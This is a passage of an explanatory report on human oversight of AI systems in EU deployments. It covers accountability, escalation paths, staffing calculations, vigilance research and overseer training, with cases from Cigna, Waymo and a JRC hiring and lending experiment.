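The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) why the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb moral and legal responsibility, but that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense.

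She argues that control of an automated system is spread among the designers, the managers, the software and the operator, but the public, the press and the courts still tend to look for an individual at the controls. Because the operator is visible and formally in charge, they hold that person responsible for an outcome he or she had little influence over. She adds that automation makes this worse by handing control back to the operator at the most difficult moments. In 2009, for example, the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 iced over in a storm, and the flight computers switched to a mode that required manual flying. The pilots could not make sense of the situation in time, and the aircraft crashed.

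Elish's detailed cases show how blame can shift, but not how often it does. An operator can also be partly at fault. According to the EDPS, the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was watching a television programme. Investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to design a system that ensured she was paying attention.

A deployer that names an overseer may wrongly assume it has dealt with the risk. If a hospital makes a radiologist responsible for an AI tool but gives her no say over its settings or her own workload, it has mainly decided who will be blamed if something goes wrong. The EDPS argues that a failure should lead to an analysis of its root causes, including the tools, alert thresholds and procedures. If an overseer misses a critical alarm, investigators should ask how many other alarms were sounding.

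### Matching accountability to control

Grote, Parker and Crowston (2026), in *Taming artificial intelligence*, propose that organisations hold people accountable only for what they can control. They define control as being able to understand a situation, predict what will happen and influence it. Accountability means having to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can pass judgement and impose consequences. Control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so, so each works badly without the other.

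Someone may be accountable for a system they cannot control, like Elish's operators, or may control a system without being accountable for it. Grote and colleagues point out that these two problems can be linked, as when a person in control passes accountability to someone who has no control. A manager who sets a target of 1 per cent and leaves the case manager to justify each discharge would be doing this.

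Where accountability should lie depends on how far the system adapts by itself:

- With a simple, explainable system, users can understand and correct its outputs, so they can answer for the outcomes. Developers answer for whether the system works and can be understood. The employer must give users time and must not penalise them for overriding.
- If the system is too complex for users to understand, accountability for outcomes moves to the developers. They can limit the risk, for example by freezing the system once it is accurate enough so that it stops changing.
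- If even developers cannot fully predict the system, they can restrict it to conditions they have tested, such as well-lit photographs for face recognition. If senior managers push them beyond what they can control, accountability rests with the senior managers.

Grote and colleagues want developers, users and their managers to negotiate this division, and to renegotiate it as the system changes. Their article is theoretical, and its propositions still need testing. They draw on some earlier evidence, including research which found that accountability reduces biases in decision-making only if people understand those biases. Warning overseers that they will answer for every error may therefore do little by itself to reduce automation bias.

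The proposal also has limits for deployers in the EU. A firm with 60 employees has little power to negotiate with a large software company, and it cannot transfer its own duties under Article 26 by contract. The Act also requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, so moving accountability to the developer does not make an arrangement lawful if overseers have no real control. The idea is still useful to an employer, which can write down what an overseer can see, predict and change for each outcome she must answer for. Where the list is empty, the employer should either give her the missing control or make someone more senior answerable.

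### An escalation path

Overseers need to know in advance what happens after they object. The EDPS checklist includes a formal mechanism that lets operators pause or halt the whole system when they suspect a systemic problem, "without risk of reprisal or adverse consequences". It calls this "stop-the-line" authority, a phrase from car factories where any worker could halt the assembly line if they saw a defect.

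Suppose a caseworker at a welfare agency notices that the system keeps recommending refusals for seasonal workers because it misreads their income. An escalation path might run like this, with job titles and deadlines that each organisation would have to adapt:

1. The caseworker overrides the recommendation and notes her reason in a sentence. She needs nobody's consent.
2. When she sees the fault for the third time, she sends the case numbers to the analyst who monitors the system across the agency. She tells her manager, who cannot hold the report back.
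3. The analyst checks other caseworkers' files the same day. If the pattern looks real, the analyst stops the system from handling seasonal workers' claims, or stops it altogether if the fault may be wider. Caseworkers decide the affected claims by hand.
4. The head of the benefits office may object but cannot restart the system alone.
5. If the two still disagree after one working day, a tie-breaker decides. This is a named person outside the benefits office, perhaps the head of legal affairs, who has a deputy. The system stays off for the affected claims in the meantime.
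6. If the tie-breaker cannot settle the matter, or a stop would delay thousands of payments, senior management decides. Whoever restarts the system signs the decision and gives written reasons.
7. The agency looks for the root cause and tells the caseworker what it found.

In the EDPS checklist, operators themselves can stop the system. An agency that reserves this power for an analyst, as in this example, must have an analyst on duty whenever the system runs. Otherwise the caseworker should be able to stop it.

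The tie-breaker also comes from the checklist, which includes a documented process and, where necessary, escalation to senior management. The EDPS describes this process for disagreements between overseers, or between an overseer and a system that reports high confidence in its output. It does not mention disagreements between an overseer and a manager, which are probably the most awkward, so an organisation should extend the process to them.

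If a caseworker overrides the refusal of a single claim and her manager wants the refusal to stand, the manager should take over the case and sign the decision. The caseworker's objection stays on the record, and she doesn't have to approve a decision she thinks is wrong. This makes the person who exercised control accountable, as Grote and colleagues recommend.

If the system is easier to stop than to restart, some stops will be false alarms, and people may wait longer for their money. The agency can reduce these delays by stopping only the affected part of the system and reviewing every stop quickly. But nobody in the chain may overrule a suspension that Article 26(5) requires.

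### An experiment in hiring and lending

Removing all these obstacles does not guarantee good oversight. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a large experiment in which professionals could freely reject an AI system's advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the results, and the team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describes the design in more detail.

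The researchers first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy to act as applicants. The applicants did as many sums as they could in five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan of 100 points, turned it into 300 and chose how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system to predict who would do well. The "fair" kind used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" kind also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, less strongly, Germans.

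In summer 2023, 706 human resources professionals and 705 banking professionals, split almost equally between the two countries, chose whom to hire or lend to. The researchers randomly assigned 474 of them to receive advice from a fair system, 477 to receive advice from a discriminatory one, and 460 to decide alone. Each participant picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told participants which kind of system they had and warned those with the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

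Participants followed neither system closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance to take a machine's advice as algorithm aversion. It is very different from the heavy reliance on wrong suggestions in the mammography experiment.

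Ignoring the system's advice reduced returns in the banking task. Participants with the discriminatory system chose borrowers who repaid 110 points on average, while following its recommendations would have brought in 120. The gap may be overstated, because the researchers did not test the systems on a separate set of applicants.

Relying only weakly on the system did not prevent discrimination either. Participants who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, the gender gap disappeared, but German participants remained biased against Italians. With the discriminatory system, participants chose Italians less often. That system's effect on gender bias is unclear because the report's summary describes a new bias against women, while the detailed results describe a smaller bias against men. In every condition, participants' stated preferences still influenced whom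 they chose.

These participants could disagree with a click and had no manager to fear, so authority and freedom from reprisal alone were not enough. They also had no financial reason to be fair, because their pay depended only on the applicants' performance. They seemed to have little insight into their own behaviour. Participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it, so an employer cannot find out how its overseers behave only by asking them.

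The evidence on employers' norms is much more limited. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a news item about the report, states that professionals often put company interests before fairness. This finding comes from interviews with 13 volunteers and later workshops with seven of them. The experiment did not include an employer, so it cannot show how much company norms influenced the choices.

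The interviewees' accounts are still plausible. Some said they would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted their company's strategy. One remarked, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination, especially by AI, even though 71 per cent of the participants in the experiment said their company had a diversity policy. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

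Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations record overrides, require explanations for them and check them for bias. This is sensible because an overseer who can override a fair system can use that power to discriminate. But if only overrides need an explanation, accepting the system's output becomes easier than overriding it. An employer could avoid this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of accepted cases, and by having someone other than the overseer's line manager review both sets of reasons.

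### How far from the business unit

If overseers tend to take their employer's side without being told to, it seems natural to move them away from the people who benefit from the system. A recruiter who reports to the head of recruitment may have to contradict a tool that her boss chose, and the same boss writes her appraisal and wants the vacancies filled. Someone in another department has less to lose by contradicting the tool.

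But monitors who leave frontline work gradually lose their knowledge of it, and distance also reduces their influence. Recruiters may not share their doubts with a monitor at headquarters whom they hardly know. Managers can dismiss her objections by saying she doesn't understand hiring, and may stop inviting her to the meetings where they choose the next tool. Ofqual's advisers were outside the organisation and couldn't change anything.

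The legal scholar Johann Laux, as summarised by the EDPS, proposes building distrust into oversight so that it does not depend on anyone's good intentions. His suggestions include limited terms or rotation for people such as auditors and review panels, and joint decisions by several people. Rotation makes it harder for reviewers to grow too close to the unit, but it also removes them just as they have learned where the system goes wrong. It therefore suits people who review samples better than those who need deep knowledge of one system.

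Most larger organisations can keep real-time overseers in the business unit and change only the arrangements that make them dependent on it. Someone outside the unit would appraise their oversight work, and no bonus would depend on how quickly they accept outputs or how often they agree with the system. The analyst who looks for patterns and the tie-breaker would both report to a different director. The caseworker or recruiter would then stay close to the cases without depending on her manager's tolerance.

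Employment status also affects overseers' independence. McClune's opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026) describes companies that dismissed senior staff and then rehired them as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them. These contractors know the work well, but a manager can remove an inconvenient one by not renewing the contract. Employers outside platform work could write job protection similar to the Platform Work Directive's into the contract, such as a fixed minimum term and a rule that the supervised unit cannot end the engagement alone.

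These measures do little when the whole company shares the same goal. If a bank's board puts cheap, fast lending first, an overseer in the compliance department may feel that pressure almost as strongly as one in the loans department. Outsiders then have to supply some of the independence. The EDPS checklist includes an independent audit that covers the operators' role as well as the software, and appeals that are easy for affected people to use. Appeals add independence because a rejected borrower, though unfamiliar with how the system works, has no reason to protect the bank's targets.

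## Time and staffing levels

Even independent overseers with full authority can do little without enough time. The AI Act does not say how much time they need, so a deployer has to work it out from its own caseload. A caseworker who reviews recommendations can usually leave some until the next day, so the deployer mainly needs to know the total amount of work. If overseers answer alarms, the deployer also has to make sure that each alarm is answered quickly.

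### Staffing a case-by-case review

For case-by-case review, the calculation is simple:

staff on duty = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ review minutes per person per day

Suppose a welfare agency's system recommends decisions on 600 claims a day. A proper review takes 6 minutes, and each caseworker has 300 minutes a day for reviews. Reviewing every claim takes 3,600 minutes a day, so the agency needs 12 caseworkers on duty. If holidays, illness and training mean that caseworkers are available on only 80 per cent of working days, the agency needs 15 on the payroll (12 ÷ 0.8).

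If the agency employs only four reviewers, an average of 3.2 will be on duty, with a combined 960 minutes for review. They can spend about 1.6 minutes on every claim, or review 160 claims properly and leave 440 unreviewed. In the first case, the agency can truthfully report that a person looks at every claim, but the reviewers won't have enough time to check any of them properly.

Planners should estimate the minutes per case by timing experienced staff on a realistic mix of claims, including some with planted errors, because a fast review that misses errors doesn't show how long a proper review takes. They need the average time, which difficult cases can raise a lot. If nine claims in ten take 4 minutes and the tenth takes 24, the average is 6. A planner who timed only ordinary claims would put 8 people on duty when 12 are needed.

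The 300 minutes are what remains of an eight-hour day after breaks, meetings, messages and questions from colleagues. The EDPS recommends a maximum workload per shift, which on these figures would be 50 claims per person. This should be a limit, not a target, because a caseworker who gets several hard claims in a row will need to stop earlier. Under the EDPS checklist, more than one person should also independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a high impact on people's rights. If the agency did this for 60 refusals a day, it would need another 360 minutes, or 1.2 more people on duty.

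Employing 15 people provides the required 12 only on average. If absences are independent, fewer than 12 people will be at work on about 35 per cent of days. With 17 employees, this falls to about 11 per cent. An agency that can let claims wait overnight may accept some understaffed days, but it needs spare capacity on other days to clear the backlog.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, described doctors who spent almost no time on each case. Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check treatments against the diagnoses for which it would pay. When they did not match, a company doctor signed off the denial. According to internal records, doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months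 in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign off 50 denials.

At 1.2 seconds each, Cigna's 300,000 denials over two months would take 100 hours to review. At one minute each, they would have taken 5,000 hours. If each doctor spent 300 minutes a day on reviews for about 40 working days, Cigna would have needed 25 doctors doing nothing else.

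Cigna disputed the account. It said that PxDx was simple sorting software rather than AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. The speed of the reviews doesn't show that the denials were wrong, because a simple mismatch between treatment and diagnosis may well be a good reason not to pay. But a doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctor's signature can have added very little to the software's decision.

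Patients sued in California in July 2023. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others continue, without ruling on whether the reviews were lawful. Since January 2025 a California law has required a licensed professional to make the decision when an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. The law does not set a minimum time for the decision.

### Answering alerts in time

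Overseers can fall behind on alerts even when they have enough hours in total to handle them. Suppose a control room receives an average of 10 alerts an hour and each takes 5 minutes to deal with. One overseer would be busy for an average of 50 minutes an hour. But alerts come in clusters. When three arrive within a few minutes, the third has to wait for the other two, even if the overseer was idle earlier in the hour.

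Queueing theory, which telephone engineers developed to decide how many lines and operators they needed, gives an estimate. Let λ be the number of alerts per hour (10) and μ the number one overseer can handle per hour (12). For a single overseer:

average wait = (λ ÷ μ) ÷ (μ − λ) = 0.83 ÷ 2 = 0.42 hours, or 25 minutes

With two overseers, an alert has to wait only if both are busy, which happens about 24.5 per cent of the time:

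average wait = 0.245 ÷ (2μ − λ) = 0.245 ÷ 14 = 0.0175 hours, or about 1 minute

| Overseers on duty | Average wait | Alerts that wait more than 30 seconds | Alerts that wait more than 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 minutes | 82% | 71% |
| 2 | 1 minute | 22% | 8% |
| 3 | 8 seconds | 5% | under 1% |

The model assumes that:

- alerts arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate
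- handling times vary widely around the 5-minute average
- overseers take alerts in order of arrival, and any overseer can deal with any alert
- overseers have no other work and someone covers their breaks

Changing the assumptions can change the answer considerably. If every alert took exactly 5 minutes, the average wait with one overseer would halve to 12.5 minutes. If alerts doubled to 20 an hour, the average wait with two overseers would be about 11 minutes. At 24 an hour or more, the model's queue would grow until the surge ended.

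The employer should then compare the wait with the reaction time, which has to cover both the wait and the time the overseer needs to understand the problem and act. If someone must pick up an alert within 5 minutes to prevent harm, one overseer is not nearly enough, and two would still be late for about one alert in 13. The average wait of 1 minute does not show these late responses. Whether they are acceptable depends on the harm. The draft European standard has clauses on reaction time and overload, so a deployer can reasonably ask the provider for figures on both.

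Round-the-clock cover is expensive. Keeping two overseers on duty at all times takes 336 hours of work a week. Someone with a 40-hour contract and 80 per cent attendance supplies 32 of those hours, so the rota needs 11 people, plus any extra staff to cover breaks. Adding people does not help if the system acts faster than anyone can respond.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 driverless vehicles

Robotaxi companies face this staffing problem on a large scale. Their vehicles drive themselves but can signal a remote employee for advice in unclear situations, such as an unusual road closure. The best-documented examples are American, so the AI Act doesn't govern them, but the staffing calculation is the same.

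Waymo's *Advice, not control* (17 February 2026) reports that the robotaxi company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. Human Progress, a website run by the Cato Institute, reports that Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule. It also reports that the Chinese company Pony.ai had one operator for every 20 vehicles in early 2025 and aimed for one for every 30 by the end of that year.

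These ratios are hard to compare. Waymo's agents answer requests, usually within seconds, and then return to a shared pool. An operator who had to monitor vehicles continuously could cover far fewer. The 3,000 also counts the whole fleet, including any vehicles charging or under repair.

A staffing ratio means little without the number of requests and the time each one takes. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies for details of their remote assistance. His office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, says all seven refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. In its reply, Waymo said it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage to plan its staffing, and that its vehicles resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. It withheld the request figures and its official ratio as confidential.

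As a hypothetical example, if each of the 3,000 vehicles needed help once an hour and each request took 30 seconds, each of the 70 agents would be busy for about 21 minutes an hour. If requests tripled, each agent would have about 64 minutes of work an hour, more than they could handle.

Waymo had such a surge on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the vehicles could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes sent a confirmation request to a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and some vehicles waited for answers in streets that were already congested. Waymo eventually paused the service.

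The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. It also reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

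The model assumes that alerts are independent, but the power cut made many vehicles send requests for help at once. Stanford CIS, the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents may have needed to free particular vehicles first. Handling requests in order of arrival does not work well in that situation. A bank or a welfare agency could have the same problem if a faulty software update made thousands of cases look suspicious overnight. An employer should therefore test its staffing plan against the worst plausible hour as well as the average one.

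Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it gave the vehicles more information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively, and it set up a system for prioritizing problems. The first change shortens the queue by removing some human checks, which is reasonable only if the vehicles are usually right without them. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say when it would increase its capacity to respond.

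Since 1 July 2026, California has required autonomous vehicle companies to staff a dedicated emergency line so that remote staff answer emergency services within 30 seconds. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says the DMV may also limit a company's fleet size when public safety requires it. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies seeking to run driverless vehicles to describe what triggers remote assistance and how quickly staff respond.

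A limit on response times suits alerts better than a fixed ratio, because it still makes sense when the technology improves or the fleet grows. In the control-room example, two overseers would miss a 30-second limit for 22 per cent of alerts, and three would miss it for 5 per cent. A time limit can encourage hasty answers, so the employer also has to check their quality. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information, although nothing suggests that the agent was rushing.

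Another way to cope with long waits is to design the system to stay safe until an overseer responds. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, writes that a driverless Aurora truck should still be safe if nobody responds to it, for instance by pulling off the motorway. This gives overseers more time to respond without adding staff. But a stopped vehicle can still do harm, as the blocked streets in San Francisco show, and a welfare claim on hold may leave a family without money.

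### Attention, rare errors and speed

The staffing formulas count every minute of an overseer's time equally, but attention can fade. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps and report occasional double steps. They missed about 15 per cent of them in the first half-hour of a two-hour session and more than a quarter after that.

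Real work does not always follow this pattern. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial in English breast screening, with 360 readers and nearly 1.2 million women. They had expected detection to fall as readers worked through a batch of mammograms, so in half of the batches they gave the second reader the images in a different order from the first. Changing the order made no real difference, and they found no decline in cancer detection over a batch. Perhaps reading mammograms keeps people more alert than watching a pointer, or perhaps the batches were too short for attention to fade. Mackworth's result is therefore a better guide for someone who watches a dashboard than for a caseworker who has to decide each claim.

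Rare errors are a problem for both time and staffing levels. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects, a task similar to baggage screening. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found much the same among professionals in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Radiologists missed 30 per cent of cancers when the researchers slipped the images into their ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent in a session where half of the images showed cancer. The radiologists worked without AI advice, so the percentages may not carry over to benefit claims, but people checking claims probably also miss a larger share of errors when errors are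 rare.

In the welfare example, each caseworker at a fully staffed agency reviews 50 claims a day. If the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, each caseworker sees about one error a day. If caseworkers miss 30 per cent of errors, three or four of the agency's 12 daily errors would get through, even though it has all the staff the formula requires. A reviewer who did well on a test with many seeded errors may do noticeably worse when errors are this rare.

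People miss more when they are rushed. Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) asked five radiologists to read CT scans at their normal speed and at twice that speed. The radiologists made major misses in 10 per cent of the scans at normal speed and 26.6 per cent at the faster speed. Five people are too few to give a reliable rate for anyone else, but an employer that halves the time per case should expect more misses unless its own tests show otherwise.

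To address these problems, the EDPS checklist says that operators should have no other tasks while they are overseeing, should rotate between tasks to avoid habituation, and should have compulsory "cool-down" periods if their decisions are high-stakes or emotionally demanding. An employer can meet the first two conditions by scheduling separate blocks, such as an hour on alerts followed by an hour on something else. It should not fill an overseer's quiet minutes with paperwork. The single overseer in the control room has only 10 spare minutes an hour and needs them to clear the queue.

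Cool-down periods also increase the number of staff needed. If they took 50 of the 300 review minutes, the welfare agency would need 15 caseworkers on duty instead of 12, and 19 on the payroll instead of 15. The EDPS doesn't suggest how long the periods should last.

Robotaxi and driverless truck companies described very different work schedules in their replies to Markey. May Mobility requires a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, plus lunch, which leaves just under seven hours of active work. Tesla's remote operators typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch. Aurora uses 12-hour shifts, three or four days in a row, and staff must leave their workstations during breaks. None of the three published error rates by hour of shift, so outsiders can't tell which schedule works best. An employer could test its own schedule by comparing overseers' missed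 errors and response times early and late in a shift.

Waymo lets tired agents log out at any time, and its software passes their work to someone else. This rule is sensible if enough colleagues are on duty. In a thinly staffed team, the remaining overseers get more work just as they are getting tired too, and people may feel too guilty to log out.

### When there are too few people

A deployer that cannot afford the staff it needs has several choices, each with a drawback. Suppose the welfare agency has four caseworkers, enough to review 160 of its 600 daily claims properly.

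The agency can put fewer cases through the system. It might use the system for one simple type of benefit, with about 160 claims a day, and decide the other 440 by hand. Every recommendation then gets a full review, but the agency gives up most of the expected savings and still needs people for the manual claims.

An organisation can review a random sample. The EDPS gives 10 per cent as an example of a rate for checking logs and wants the sample to include both positive and negative outcomes. Reviewing 10 per cent of 600 claims would take 360 minutes, little more than one person's day. If the system makes 12 errors a day, the sample will contain only one or two of them, and the rest will go uncorrected.

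Sampling is much better at revealing a recurring fault. Suppose a fault affects six claims a day and a reviewer recognises it four times out of five. A 10 per cent sample has about a 39 per cent chance of revealing it on the first day and a 92 per cent chance within five days. By then the fault will have affected 30 people, so the agency must be able to find them and correct the decisions on their claims. Sampling therefore suits reversible decisions. If the decisions significantly affect people, those left unreviewed may also count as solely automated under data protection law.

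The four caseworkers can choose cases by risk instead. If the system recommends 60 refusals and 540 approvals a day, they could review every refusal and use the remaining time for 100 approvals. This protects the people with the most to lose, but 440 approvals still go through unread. Some may award too little money, and the claimants may not notice. The caseworkers should choose the 100 approvals at random, because otherwise nobody will learn whether the agency has misjudged where the risk lies.

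Reviewing only the cases that the system flags takes even less staff time, but it misses any error the system doesn't detect. The agency can partly make up for this by also reviewing a small random sample of unflagged cases to estimate how many errors the alerts miss.

An organisation can maintain the quality of review by slowing down. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more staff or move work to another centre. This works well for a temporary peak, but it would not work for the welfare agency, which receives 600 claims a day and can review 160. The backlog would grow by 440 claims a day, reaching 2,200 after one working week, and claimants would wait longer and longer for money they may need immediately.

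None of these options lets a deployer drop a review that the provider's instructions require.

The remaining option is not to use the system, which the agency should consider before it cuts any jobs. If deciding a claim entirely by hand takes 10 minutes, the agency needs 20 caseworkers on duty and 25 on the payroll. With the system and a full 6-minute review, it needs 15 on the payroll, a saving of 10 posts. A business case based on keeping only four caseworkers and saving 21 posts leaves out most of the staff time needed for review. If the agency can justify buying the system only on that basis, it should keep deciding claims by hand.

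## Training, information and keeping skills

A caseworker with six minutes for each claim also needs to know what to look for and to have the evidence in front of her. Article 26(2) of the AI Act covers these needs under "training" and "support". Both need continued funding, because systems change and because people may get worse at tasks they no longer do themselves.

### AI literacy and training for overseers

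Article 4 of the Act used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk duties, weakened this requirement in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". They still have to consider what their staff already know, where they will use the system and whom it will affect. (Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* carries the current text.)

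In a recital, the European Union explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller firms. The new Article 4 shifts some of the work to the Commission, which must publish practical examples of how to comply.

Article 4 already applies, and it covers every organisation that provides or deploys AI, including a shop whose staff use a chatbot to write advertisements. Article 26(2) covers only deployers of high-risk systems and will not apply before December 2027, but it requires more, because overseers must actually have the necessary competence and training. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the 2026 amendment did not change that wording. An employer might satisfy Article 4 with a good online course, even if one recruiter learned little from it. But if that recruiter oversees the ranking tool and cannot tell what a score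 means, the employer is in breach of Article 26(2).

The European Commission warned in *AI Literacy*, its 2025 questions and answers, that asking staff to read the instructions for use may not be enough. The warning was about the old Article 4, but it is even more relevant to overseers, who have to recognise faults.

### A training sequence

In its checklist, the EDPS asks for compulsory training before people start work with a system, covering what it can and cannot do and how it might fail. The welfare agency whose system misreads the income of seasonal workers could begin training with this problem and the other known weaknesses listed in the instructions for use, the provider's answers to its questions and its own record of errors. Knowing about the seasonal income problem would help a caseworker much more than a general lecture on machine learning, because she could look for that error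 in her cases.

She then practises on old claims. She decides each one, sees the correct answer and discusses any mistake with an experienced colleague. The claims should include every known type of system failure, but most of the system's outputs should be correct, or she will only learn to distrust it. The EDPS also includes ethical decision-making in training, which suits group discussion better than marked exercises.

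The caseworker then practises intervening in a test copy of the system. She overrides a recommendation, records her reason, reports a pattern to the analyst and, if she has the authority, stops the system. This practice can reveal problems that a slide presentation would not, such as a user account that lacks permission to use the stop button.

The agency can assess her with a seeded-error test like the one it uses for candidates, but with new cases. If she fails, she needs more practice and should not oversee the system alone. The result is also better evidence than an attendance list if an authority asks whether the agency's overseers are competent.

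The EDPS points out that an update can make this training obsolete. If the provider fixes the fault with seasonal income but introduces one with housing costs, the caseworker may keep checking seasonal income and miss the new fault. Before a new version goes live, the agency should run old claims through it and use those whose results change for a short training session and another test. The contract should require the provider to give enough notice for this.

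The EDPS also wants refresher training for senior managers. They set the workload and the targets, so they need to know what a proper review involves.

### Warnings, practice with errors and feedback

Experiments suggest that warnings about automation bias can reduce some kinds of error but not others. In the simulated flight experiment by Skitka and colleagues, participants trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, but the training did not reduce the number of events they missed when the automated aid failed to announce them. A caseworker who has been warned may therefore question a doubtful refusal but still overlook something the system never flagged.

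In *Framing the fallibility of computer-aided detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told people about the drawbacks of a computer aid before they searched mammograms with it. A mild warning had no effect, but a stronger one with firmer instructions reduced over-reliance. A manual's sentence about automation bias is probably closer to the mild warning.

Practice with errors lets people experience a failure instead of only hearing about it. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to manage faults in a simulated process plant with an automated aid. Those who had experienced a few of the aid's failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but they still did not always check it fully.

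The kinds of error people meet in training can affect how they handle later ones. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, gave 45 people three and a half hours of training on a similar simulation and tested them a week later. Those who had trained with a system that sometimes missed faults were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis in the test. The groups also finished training with different levels of trust in the system, but these differences disappeared during the test. These results are a reason to practise with several kinds of error and to repeat the practice.

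Feedback may help most when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. A short block with common targets and immediate feedback worked, keeping participants alert through a longer period with rare targets and no feedback. An employer could copy this by starting a shift with ten practice cases, half of them containing errors, and showing the answer after each.

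All these experiments took place in laboratories, and none followed overseers through months of ordinary work, so they do not show how often an employer should repeat the training. An employer could find out by retesting its overseers after, say, three and six months, counting both the errors they catch and the times they wrongly override the system.

### The case file and the logs

Training is of little use if the overseer cannot see the evidence. A caseworker reviewing a refusal needs the claimant's documents as well as the data the system extracted from them, because the system may have extracted the data incorrectly. If she has six minutes per case and opening the documents requires a separate login and a two-minute wait, she loses at least a third of her review time.

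The EDPS also wants screens to mask sensitive data that a reviewer does not strictly need. Hiding a claimant's place of birth may keep a prejudiced reviewer from using it. But an analyst looking for discrimination across many cases may need that kind of information, so the two need different views of the same case. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, lets deployers of high-risk systems process, as an exception, sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data will not suffice, and they must tightly limit access to the data and delete it afterwards.

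Logs let overseers reconstruct what happened. A useful log records the system's version, the input data, the output and what the reviewer did. Without the version number, an analyst cannot tell whether a rise in refusals began with an update. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's page, requires deployers to keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. If people can challenge a decision for a year, an agency that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to explain the decision. Data protection law also limits how long the agency can keep logs, so the agency should choose a period and record its reasons.

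### Confidence scores

The EDPS checklist includes displaying a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how certain its output is. The score is meaningful only if it matches how often the system is correct, so about 90 per cent of outputs with a score of 90 per cent should be correct. The deployer can check this against a sample of cases with known answers.

Even accurate confidence scores can mislead people about where the errors are. Suppose a system marks 900 outputs as 98 per cent certain and 100 as 70 per cent certain. If the scores are accurate, there are 18 errors in the large group (900 × 0.02) and 30 in the small one (100 × 0.3). A reviewer who reads only the doubtful cases will miss 18 of the 48 errors. Scores are good for deciding where to spend extra time, but someone still has to sample the high-scoring outputs.

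### When explanations help

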